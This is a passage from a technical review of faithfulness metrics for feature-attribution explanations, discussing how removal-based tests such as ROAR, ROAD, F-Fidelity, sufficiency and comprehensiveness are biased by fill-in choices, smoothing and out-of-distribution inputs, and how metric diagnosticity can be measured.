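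$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{correcting term}} .$$

The outcome determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The feature information is what the pixel values add about the class once the mask is known, and this is the part the test should measure. The mask information is what can be learned about the class from the shape of the removed region alone. The correcting term is what the mask would still add about the class once the filled-in picture is known. If the mask is visible in the picture, it adds nothing further, so the correcting term is zero and all the mask information counts towards the outcome.

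In the left-or-right example, the values in bits are:

| | Grey patch | Fill-in that hides the patch completely |
|---|---|---|
| Feature information | 0 | 0 |
| Mask information | 1 | 1 |
| Correcting term | 0 | 1 |
| Outcome | 1 | 0 |

If an attribution found the object, the retrained network should only be able to guess. This happens when the patch is hidden, but when the patch is grey, the network can be right every time.

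The leak is large on real pictures. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the full pictures. A second small network learned to detect almost without error which pixels had been set to a fixed colour, so the correcting term must be close to zero. Leakage may also explain why Hooker and colleagues found gradients worse than random, since a mask made from gradients can help the retrained network, while a random mask reveals nothing about the class.

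### Filling gaps from neighbouring pixels

To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues fill each gap with a weighted average of the eight surrounding pixels, a method they call *noisy linear imputation*:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations are solved together. Adding a little random noise prevents a network from detecting exact averages. The resulting metric, *remove and debias* (ROAD), uses this fill-in with the original network and without retraining, so it avoids the objection that ROAR tests a different model.

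Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, removing either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. The table gives Spearman correlations between the resulting rankings.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, retrained networks | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, original network | 0.01 | 0.58 |
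| Retrained and original networks, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained and original networks, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the rankings from the two removal orders did not agree at all. For example, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad ranked last among four related methods in one order and first in the other. With noisy linear imputation, it ranked first in both. Retraining also made little difference to the rankings once the fill-in was less conspicuous. Evaluating one attribution method took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD.

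The second row of the table is unusually direct evidence that artificial inputs cause disagreement, because only the fill-in changes, while the network, pictures and explanations stay the same. In the decision-tree study with textured backgrounds, by contrast, the tree changed as well. Some of the remaining disagreement may be legitimate, because one removal order tests whether the prediction depends on the removed pixels and the other tests whether the remaining pixels still support it. Rong and colleagues suggest that perfect agreement might not be desirable.

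Their results on Food-101, a larger collection of high-resolution photographs, are weaker. Noisy linear imputation made the two removal orders agree better when they retrained the network, but slightly worse when they didn't, and ROAD doesn't retrain. They note that the methods' curves often lie very close together on this dataset, so small differences can change their ranking. Rankings with and without retraining still agreed closely, so there is broader support for skipping retraining to save computation than for using imputation to make the two removal orders more consistent.

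### Smoother maps get better results

Smoothing an attribution map replaces each pixel's value with an average of the values around it. The calculation doesn't involve the network, so it can't add information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, express this with the data processing inequality. If $A$ is the map, $k(A)$ the processed map, $X$ the picture and $Z$ the network together with the attribution method, then

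$$I(Z; k(A)\mid X) \le I(Z; A\mid X).$$

Smoothing nevertheless improves the results of both ROAR and ROAD. Song and colleagues made 81 comparisons with each, using three datasets, nine kinds of map, and removal of 10, 30 or 50% of the pixels. Smoothing lowered the accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 comparisons with ROAR and 78 with ROAD. Taking the highest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood lowered it in 74 comparisons with ROAR and 76 with ROAD. Some of the differences were small.

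*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a case of this. The attribution method it introduced did slightly worse on ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, and smoothing its maps closed the gap.

The inequality alone doesn't prove that the metrics are wrong when they give smoothed maps higher scores. Smoothing could make a noisy map more accurate without adding information, just as the average of ten thermometer readings is usually closer to the true temperature than a single reading. A comparison of two kinds of random mask is stronger evidence of bias, since neither kind depends on the network. Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from photographs of 200 bird species, then retrained the network.

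| Share of the picture removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

ROAR thus rates a random rectangle far above random pixels. Removing a rectangle does destroy more information, so the result is not exactly an artefact. Neighbouring pixels can substitute for one another, like the two problems in the OR bank example, so removing a few has little effect while the others remain. But this redundancy is a property of photographs, and it gives any compact map an advantage regardless of what the network uses.

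Song and colleagues also measured each mask's total variation, which is low when neighbouring pixels mostly have the same value. Across the attribution methods, this measure accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. They recommend reporting it alongside the ROAR results. Comparing each method with random masks of a similar shape would be a further safeguard, because a map may beat scattered random pixels just by being compact.

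They also construct a case in which a map's ROAR result improves when the map loses all its information about the network. A picture has two pixels, each on or off at random, and its class is the state of the first pixel. One attribution marks whichever pixel the network relies on, which may be the second, while another always marks the first. The constant attribution scores better because removing the first pixel always destroys the information about the class. If a badly trained network relied on the second pixel, an attribution that correctly marked it would score worse under ROAR.

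### Separating the removal order from the fill-in

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, treat the order in which pixels are removed and the choice of what replaces them as separate sources of disagreement. Replacements range from the average colour to the output of diffusion models, which generate realistic pictures.

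They first propose measuring how far each fill-in takes the pictures outside the range where the model is reliable. Fill-ins with similar values on this measure tend to produce consistent rankings. They also propose combining the two removal orders into one metric, the *symmetric relevance gain*, which is the area under the curve for removing the least influential features first minus the area for removing the most influential first. Across 40 fill-ins, this metric ranked the attribution methods consistently.

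A simple calculation shows why subtraction can help. Suppose replacing $k$ features lowers the score by $h(k)$ merely because the picture looks strange, whichever features they are. If $s_{\text{least}}(k)$ and $s_{\text{most}}(k)$ are the scores that the two orders would give without this effect, then

$$\big[s_{\text{least}}(k) - h(k)\big] - \big[s_{\text{most}}(k) - h(k)\big] = s_{\text{least}}(k) - s_{\text{most}}(k),$$

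and the strangeness cancels. It cancels only to the extent that it depends on the number of features removed. The two orders usually remove regions of different shapes, and a compact hole may look more or less strange to a network than scattered ones.

Another drawback of the combined metric is that it averages metrics that test different claims. Its rankings may be consistent, but an auditor can't tell from a middling value which of the two claims an explanation supports.

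### Explanations trained on the metric

Two groups in 2026 used deletion and insertion as training objectives. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce attribution maps for a fixed classifier. Ranking pixels involves sorting, which has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation to train the network directly on the two metrics.

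They removed the squares of a grid instead of optimising individual pixels, varied the grid's size and position at random, and penalised isolated peaks in the map. Optimising individual pixels would have let the network exploit fine-grained artefacts and weaknesses specific to the classifier's design. The need for these precautions suggests that deletion and insertion, applied pixel by pixel, also reward maps that confuse the classifier. The precautions also favour compact maps, which removal metrics already tend to rate highly.

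The table compares this method, after three further training steps on each test image, with integrated gradients and TIS, which removes sets of image patches. All three explain a vision transformer's predictions on 50,000 ImageNet images. The last two metrics use the map to darken the less important parts of each image. One is the average percentage fall in the classifier's score, and the other is the percentage of images whose score rises.

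| Metric | Better | Trained on the metrics | TIS | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | lower | **0.122** | 0.142 | 0.186 |
| Insertion | higher | **0.649** | 0.638 | 0.554 |
| Average fall | lower | 12.5 | **11.2** | 22.9 |
| Pictures whose score rises | higher | 42.3 | **45.6** | 33.4 |

The trained method leads on the two metrics in its training objective but not on the other two. It still does much better than integrated gradients on all four, so it has learned more than how to exploit one metric. It also has the smallest average fall on a second transformer. Schinagl and colleagues describe deletion and insertion as proxies for explanation quality that are known to be sensitive to the values used to replace removed pixels.

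In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a similar network and evaluated it by insertion minus deletion on 1,000 photographs. Its average score over four classifiers was 0.494, compared with 0.455 for the best competitor, which they tested on only three of them. The network came fifth on one older classifier. Randomising the classifier's weights changed the network's maps almost completely, which suggests that the network doesn't simply outline the object in every picture.

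To test how the fill-in for removed pixels affects the results, Møller and colleagues compared three methods on one classifier using noise, zeros and blur. Their own method's result ranged from 0.26 with blur to 0.47 with zeros, but it came first each time. They had trained it on the same three fill-ins, so a fill-in not used in training would be a harder test.

Møller and colleagues' theory assumes that the best set of $n$ features is always part of the best set of $n+1$. Interactions between features can violate this. Suppose a past default alone gives an applicant a refusal score of 0.3, while high debt and a short credit history give 0.7 together and nothing separately. The best single feature is the default, but the best pair is debt and credit history, so no ranking can put both sets first. Møller and colleagues concede that the assumption is arguably unrealistic for many real models,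 but reply that anyone who presents a single importance map makes it implicitly.

A method can also benefit from a classifier's weaknesses without any such training. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, removed pixels in order of attribution and filled the gaps with a simple inpainting algorithm to avoid visible artefacts. With integrated gradients, the network's output fell by far the fastest at first, then levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, small changes that fool a network without altering what people see. The network is sensitive to those pixels, but it may not have relied on them for its original output, so a steep early fall is ambiguous even when the fill-in looks natural.

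### Realistic replacements

Generative models could make altered pictures realistic, either while computing an attribution or while testing one. With the usual black baseline, the straight path of integrated gradients passes through unnaturally dark pictures. Several recent methods use a generative model to find a curved path through more natural ones. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that these methods also change the baseline, so an improvement may come entirely from the new baseline. For a fixed baseline, changing the path can't change the total of the attributions. It only redistributes credit between features that interact, so it has no effect in an additive model.

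The experiments covered two generative models, three sets of photographs, two classifiers and nine metrics. In the first experiment, each baseline stayed the same but the path was straightened. For one generative model, the straight path did significantly better than the original in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. For the other, it did better in 10 and worse in 13. In the second experiment, random noise served as the baseline, without a generative model. The table gives averages for the first two metrics.

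| Version of integrated gradients | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Black baseline, straight path | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Better of the two generative models | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| One noise baseline, straight path | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Average over 16 noise baselines, straight paths | **0.090** | **0.458** |

Curved generative paths therefore offered no consistent benefit in these tests. The large gain over the black baseline may come partly from a match between the baseline and the fill-in colour. Kavak and Wachinger's metrics replace pixels with the average colour of the dataset, which noise centred on mid-grey resembles more than black does. They used this simple fill-in throughout, so their results don't show whether a realistic one would improve the metrics.

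Rong and colleagues trained a generative network to fill the gaps left by removed pixels so that a second network could not tell which pixels were new. The next table shows a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy after the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients with SmoothGrad were removed. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 84.5%.

| Fill-in | Network | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
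|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour | Original | 44.1% | 14.7% | 10.9% |
| Noisy linear | Original | 67.7% | 45.6% | 24.6% |
| Generative | Original | 74.5% | 66.6% | 25.5% |
| Fixed colour | Retrained | 74.9% | 75.0% | 65.2% |
| Noisy linear | Retrained | 69.7% | 67.5% | 60.4% |
| Generative | Retrained | 74.8% | 70.7% | 59.4% |

When half the pixels are removed, the original network's accuracy ranges from 15 to 67% for the same explanations, depending only on how the removed pixels are filled in. The generative fill-in looked the most natural and hid the mask best, but it added false details, such as new markings on a dog, and produced artefacts when most of the picture was missing. Rong and colleagues recommend noisy linear imputation instead, partly because it needs no training or tuning.

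A realistic fill-in can also restore the feature the test is meant to remove. Given a picture of a dog with its head removed, a generative model will probably fill in a new head. The classifier's score then stays high, and the metric counts the head as unimportant even if the classifier relied on it. This may be one reason accuracy stayed at 66.6% with half the pixels gone, but the more natural pictures could also explain it, and the accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right.

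The same would happen with a loan application. A model that fills in a missing debt from the applicant's monthly repayments will put back almost the original figure, so the refusal score will hardly move, even if the credit model used only debt. A realistic fill-in therefore tests whether a feature gave the credit model information that the other features didn't. An auditor who wants to know whether the model used debt at all needs a replacement that changes the figure substantially, even if that makes the applicant less realistic.

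*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this conflict by using artificial bird images, for which it is known what is behind a removed wing. Ordinary photographs don't record what is behind an object, but researchers can instead train the classifier on pictures with missing regions.

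## Training models to accept missing inputs

Replacing part of an input with realistic content keeps the input typical, but may restore information the test was meant to remove. The alternative is to leave the gap visible and train the model on inputs with gaps, so that it learns to handle them. This approach suits text because a special mask token can stand for a missing word.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, first question Hooker and colleagues' objection that a drop in accuracy could come from lost information or from unfamiliar inputs. They reply that for a single trained model there are no separate causes to identify, because replacing the words is what changed the output. Making the altered text familiar would require different training data, which would produce a different model.

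Their own objection concerns the expectation that an explanation describes what the model learned from its data. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and an explanation compares its score for "awful" with its score for the mask token. The mask token never appeared in the dictionary, so its score depends largely on the network's starting weights and training settings. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed could therefore change the attribution. A metric that uses the masked input has the same problem.

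### Five ways of removing a word

To test how unfamiliar different kinds of gap are to a model, Hase and colleagues trained two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, ten times each on two datasets. They removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the words and measured how much accuracy fell. They compared five ways of removing a word: replacing it with the mask token, making the network's attention ignore it, deleting it and closing the gap, setting its internal vector to zero, and averaging the classifier's output over plausible replacements proposed by a language model.

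The mask token and the attention method reduced accuracy the least. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 5.5 percentage points. Averaging over plausible words produces the most natural sentences, but it was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method. This may be because accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange an input is. If a language model completes "the film was ..." with "great", the classifier can classify the new sentence correctly and still not match the original label.

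The experiment supports the argument about random seeds only indirectly, because it measured how much accuracy the ten networks lost. A direct test would check whether the networks gave different scores to the same shortened text.

The proposed remedy, *counterfactual training*, adds a copy of each example in a training batch, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared.

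The metric values also changed. The table gives results on SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. Values are in hundredths of a probability. Random search tries many random rationales and keeps the one that scores best on the metric.

| Explanation method | Sufficiency, ordinary training (lower is better) | Sufficiency, counterfactual training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual training |
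|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |

With ordinary training, random search found rationales that made the network slightly more confident than the whole text did. Hase and colleagues think unfamiliar inputs make the metrics easier to optimise, because a search can more easily find a few words that push the probability close to 0 or 1. They warn that better explanation scores are not a reason to prefer an ordinarily trained model.

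Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not agree more closely after counterfactual training. Hase and colleagues report results for eight explanation methods on five datasets. The average Spearman correlation between the methods' rankings on the two metrics is 0.87 for ordinary networks and 0.84 for counterfactually trained ones. Several of the methods optimise each metric separately, so these correlations compare methods rather than fixed explanations. Even so, they provide no evidence that strange inputs were causing the two metrics to disagree.

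### Fine-tuning on random masks

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to images and time series. It fine-tunes a copy of a trained network on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share $\beta$ of each input. Unlike the gaps in ROAR, random gaps don't reveal anything about the class, and the same fine-tuned copy works for every explanation.

The evaluation then keeps to the amount of removal that the copy has seen. For a rationale $R$ in an input with $d$ features, it removes a random selection of

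$$\min\big(\alpha\,|R|,\; \beta d\big)$$

features from the rationale, where $\alpha$ is the share one would like to remove. If an image has 1,000 patches, the rationale has 400, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the test removes 100 patches instead of 200. A second test applies the same limit to the features outside the rationale. Both measure the drop in accuracy over a dataset.

Zheng and colleagues tested the metric on explanations they could rank by quality, which they made by mixing increasing amounts of random noise into the output of an established attribution method. They assumed that more noise makes an explanation worse. The table shows the rank correlation between each metric's ordering and the expected one, combined over rationales covering 5 to 95% of the input. A value of 1 means that the two orderings match, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. "Partial removal"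 removes a random part of the rationale but uses the original network.

| Explanations and data | Features removed | Full removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared SmoothGrad, CIFAR-100 photographs | Rationale | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 photographs | Rationale | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, Tiny ImageNet photographs | Rationale | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
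| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet photographs | Rationale | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, boiler sensor data | All others | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients, two text datasets | Either | 1.00 | not tested | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity does at least as well as the other metrics in every row. Its weakest result is on CIFAR-100 with Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of a picture. In that case, the other three metrics tended to score the noisier explanations higher. For full removal, a likely reason is that noise scatters the missing pixels, and scattered gaps harm an ordinary network more than compact ones.

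Much of the improvement comes from removing less of the input. Partial removal with the original network recovers the exact order in four of the six rows. Fine-tuning a second network makes a difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100 and for the boiler data, and is unnecessary where partial removal is enough.

The limit on removal can also help show how many features matter. Suppose the features fall into tiers of importance and the attribution ranks the tiers correctly. As the rationale grows to include the whole top tier, the test removes more top-tier features and the drop in accuracy rises. Once the rationale is larger than that tier and the limit applies, the test removes the same number of features but takes some from lower tiers, so the drop shrinks. Zheng and colleagues prove that this turning point indicates the size of the top tier under these idealised assumptions.

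On text, the simplest metric did as well as F-Fidelity. Zheng and colleagues infer that text models are robust to missing words and recommend simpler metrics for them. The large gains from counterfactual training don't necessarily contradict this result, because the two experiments measured different things. Missing words can shift a metric's values by many points without changing a coarse ranking, especially when the candidates differ by 20% noise at each step. They are therefore more likely to change whether an explanation meets a fixed pass mark than how it ranks.

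### Faithfulness as two conditions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make familiarity part of the definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful to a model, for a chosen family of interventions, if it meets two conditions:

- *Agreement*: the attribution predicts the effect of each intervention to within a tolerance $\xi$, before anyone carries it out.
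- *Validity*: the model's training included that kind of intervention.

For the removal of a set of features $S$, agreement requires

$$\Big|\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i - \big[s(x)-s(x_{\setminus S})\big]\Big| \le \xi .$$

This definition is close to infidelity, except that it must hold for every intervention in the family instead of on average. Validity does not make it easier to satisfy when features interact. At the AND bank, even the best attribution is wrong by ⅓ for every removal, no matter how much the bank's model was trained on incomplete applications. The definition also does not specify which interventions to include, and an attribution that is exact for single removals can fail once the family includes pairs.

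The researchers at Guide Labs built a language model called Steerling-8B to meet these conditions. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained to restore masked words in 1.35 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). The mask token therefore has a learned meaning, "no information here", and serves as the baseline for integrated gradients. Training covered both ends of the path, the mask and the actual word, but the points between them are mixtures of the two. Because training replaced whole tokens, it never included these mixtures, although the paper describes the path as consisting of states the model was trained on.

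Steerling-8B also passes its internal state through a layer of about 33,000 named concepts, a larger set of unnamed ones and a remainder. The logit of each possible next token is the exact sum of their contributions. Agreement is perfect for changes made in that layer because the model's last step is additive. Named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 88% of the size of these contributions before instruction tuning and 89% after.

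The four interpretability metrics reported for Steerling-8B all concern the concepts. None tests whether the attributions for input words predict what happens when those words are masked. The training gives good reason to expect input attributions to be valid, but agreement has not yet been shown.

An experiment on the concepts shows why validity has to be established separately for each kind of intervention. Adding a concept's direction to the model's internal state should make the model write about that concept. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts had no such effect at any strength, and the text got worse. The researchers traced this to the training, which had included masked words but no additions to the internal state. In a comparison of two short runs, training with these additions raised the combined rating for concept and text quality from 1.09 to 1.19 out of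 2.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Most current language models, such as Llama and Mistral, generate text from left to right and were trained without masked words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, address a different fault in the metrics for these models. Soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat each word's attribution as a probability. The sufficiency test keeps a word with that probability and otherwise sets its vector to zero, and the comprehensiveness test does the reverse. The sufficiency test therefore keeps more of the text when an attribution's values are higher overall. On film reviews, it kept an average of 80 words with random attributions and 18 with integrated gradients, and the random attributions scored better on sufficiency (0.132 against 0.089, where higher is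 better).

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every attribution to a power $a$ chosen so that the average probability equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i^{\,a} = \pi .$$

For example, the attributions (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) and their squares (0.81, 0.25, 0.04) rank three words identically but keep 1.6 and 1.1 words on average. After the correction, the two are identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. The table gives averages over five datasets, and higher is better throughout. Grad-ELLM is their attribution method, which combines gradients with the model's attention. Value zeroing blanks one word at a time inside the network.

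| Attribution | Sufficiency, Llama | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Sufficiency, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | **0.919** | 0.454 | **0.520** |

When the amount of text is controlled, random attributions come last on sufficiency, as they should. On comprehensiveness, they still beat attention and value zeroing on Llama and tie with integrated gradients on Mistral. Huang and Chan note that the methods beat random attributions only when $\pi$ is above about 0.5, but they can't tell whether the models need that much context or the attributions rank the wrong words highest.

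Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama depends on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where its comprehensiveness is 2.40. A value of 1 corresponds to blanking the entire input, so blanking some of the words changed the output more than blanking all of them. Even random attributions reached 1.89. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM drops from first to fourth of nine. Huang and Chan also used its results on these metrics to choose how many of the model's layers it draws on. When they held the model's attention fixed at its values for the original text, Grad-ELLM ranked seventh on comprehensiveness.

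Values above 1 suggest that the altered inputs are still unlike the model's training data, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that their correction does not solve this problem. Using equal amounts of text makes the comparison between explanations fairer, but it does not make either measurement more trustworthy.

### A fine-tuned copy is a different model

F-Fidelity computes its results on a fine-tuned copy of the model, but the person who needs the explanation is using the original. Correctly ranking explanations by how much noise was added to them is weak evidence that the results also apply to the original, because heavy noise makes an explanation worse for almost any model that can do the task.

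Fine-tuning on missing inputs can also change which features a model relies on, as retraining does in ROAR. If a credit model uses only debt, the copy may learn to use the monthly repayments when debt is missing. For a refused applicant, the scores might be:

| Information about the applicant | Original model | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| Debt and repayments | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Repayments only | 0.2 | 0.9 |
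| Debt only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Removing debt lowers the original model's score by 0.7 but does not change the copy's score. An explanation that correctly names debt as the reason would therefore fail a comprehensiveness test on the copy.

Hase and colleagues raise the same objection to metrics that use a separate evaluation model, and avoid it by training the classifier itself on the incomplete texts too. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, require the measured model and the deployed model to be the same. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets, leaving half of each batch intact and masking the other half at a random rate between 0 and 100%. People would use this fine-tuned model itself, so measuring faithfulness doesn't require a separate copy.

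Training on masked texts did not reduce accuracy on complete texts, but it took roughly twice as many passes through the data. The larger version of RoBERTa also sometimes failed to converge on two artificial datasets. When every word was masked, ordinary classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common class, while those trained on masked texts did about as well. The researchers also compared the network's internal activity on masked test texts with its activity on randomly masked validation texts. Only the networks trained on masked texts consistently passed this check. The check can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that an input is familiar.

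They then masked the highest-ranked words in steps, recomputing the attribution after each one, and measured how far performance fell below its level under random masking. On short film reviews, the area between the two performance curves was 12% for gradients, 32% for signed integrated gradients and 52% for removing one word at a time. A search that optimised the metric directly reached 56%. The last two methods have an advantage because they use the same masks as the metric.

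Using one model throughout removes the mismatch, but the redundancy remains. If the bank deploys the model in the right-hand column of the table, removing debt really does change nothing. But that model behaves like the OR bank, so training on missing inputs can create the kind of interaction that makes comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree. The training also hides which of the two figures the model uses when both are present, as a realistic fill-in does.

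It is harder to judge how much masking reduces the performance of large language models. During Steerling-8B's main training run, the typical masking rate rose gradually from 20 to 80%, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. In two short runs from the final checkpoint, rates spread evenly between 0 and 100% raised the score from 29.8 to 41.6%, while rates around 80% lowered it to 28.0%. After further training, the model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 to 67.3% for six open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of masking. The paper's smaller experiments found that the concept layer reduced performance only slightly, but they did not measure the effect of masking.

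Only whoever trains the model can use this remedy. An auditor who receives a finished credit model can remove random parts of the input and see how well accuracy holds up, which Zheng and colleagues recommend doing before choosing a metric. For language models that follow instructions, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest stating in the prompt that some of the text has been redacted. That would leave the deployed model unchanged, but an auditor would need to test whether the model handles the gaps as intended.

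## Checking whether a metric can tell a good explanation from a bad one

Training a model on incomplete inputs removes one source of error from a faithfulness metric, but it doesn't establish that the metric ranks explanations correctly. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) proposed a direct test that takes pairs of explanations of the same output, one more faithful than the other, and measures how often the metric ranks the more faithful one higher. Because the test only compares explanations, it doesn't need a perfect value for the metric to reach. Needing one was a weak point of the decision-tree study.

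The idea came from a disagreement between metrics. A small text classifier labelled the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive. Chan and colleagues ranked four explanations of that output by sufficiency and by the *flip fraction*, which is the share of words one must delete, most important first, before the predicted class changes.

| Explanation | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by flip fraction |
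|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 1 |
| Word omission | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |

The best explanation under each metric is the worst under the other, and Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is −0.8.

### Diagnosticity

Write $u \succ v$ if explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ if the metric $F$ ranks $u$ above $v$. The *diagnosticity* of the metric is

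$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v).$$

It is 1 for a metric that is always right and ½ for one that guesses at random. Estimating it requires pairs whose true order is known, but nobody can be certain of the order for a trained network. Chan and colleagues therefore use pairs in which $u$ is more faithful with a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, for some small $\varepsilon$. For $v$, they give each word a random number between 0 and 1. For $u$, they use LIME, word omission (the drop in probability when one word is deleted), gradients or integrated gradients. They argue that $u$ is very likely to be more faithful because it depends on the model's behaviour and $v$ does not.

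They also prove that the estimate differs from the true diagnosticity by no more than $\varepsilon$. However, the proof assumes that the metric is as accurate on pairs of one real and one random explanation as on any others. That is doubtful, because such pairs should be unusually easy to tell apart. Suppose a metric ranks 95% of them correctly but only 55% of pairs of real explanations. If an auditor encounters both kinds equally often, the metric's diagnosticity is 0.75, yet the test gives 0.95 even with $\varepsilon = 0$.

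The real explanation may also be the worse one in some pairs. Two of the six variants that Chan and colleagues use keep only the size of a word's gradient or integrated gradient and drop its sign, so a word that counts against the predicted class can rank first. Such pairs pull a good metric's measured diagnosticity towards ½. If the real explanation were the worse one in one pair in ten, and the metric picked the better explanation equally often in both kinds of pair, a measured value of 0.77 would correspond to a true diagnosticity of 0.84.

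Chan and colleagues tested six metrics on BERT and a convolutional network, using sentences from film reviews, full film reviews and news articles. They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination. One metric, monotonicity, is the correlation between the attributions and the probabilities recorded as words are added from least to most important, unlike the all-or-nothing version that failed on documents. Another, the single-word flip, is 1 if deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted class and 0 otherwise.

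| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Average model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Flip fraction | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Single-word flip | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Sufficiency scores only 0.3 percentage points higher than monotonicity, a difference about as large as chance could produce with this many pairs. The better argument for sufficiency is that it takes less computation.

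The single-word flip looks far worse than a coin toss, but ties explain most of that. The estimate counts a tie as a failure, and this metric has only two possible values. Chan and colleagues note that deleting the top-ranked word changes the decision at most 14% of the time, even with recent explanation methods, so most pairs tie at 0. If $w$ is the share of pairs the metric gets right and $l$ the share it gets wrong, counting each tie as half gives

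$$w + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - w - l) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - l),$$

which for BERT is at most 54%. The metric is nearly uninformative, but there is no sign that it systematically favours random explanations.

### Removing part of each word

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all the words in a rationale alike, even when their attributions differ. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) proposed soft metrics that blank part of every word. The soft metrics that Huang and Chan later corrected are similar, but blank whole words at random. In Zhao and Aletras's *soft sufficiency* test, a word with an attribution of 0.8 keeps about 80% of the numbers that represent it, and in their *soft comprehensiveness* test it keeps about 20%. Zhao and Aletras expected these milder changes to produce fewer out-of-distribution inputs.

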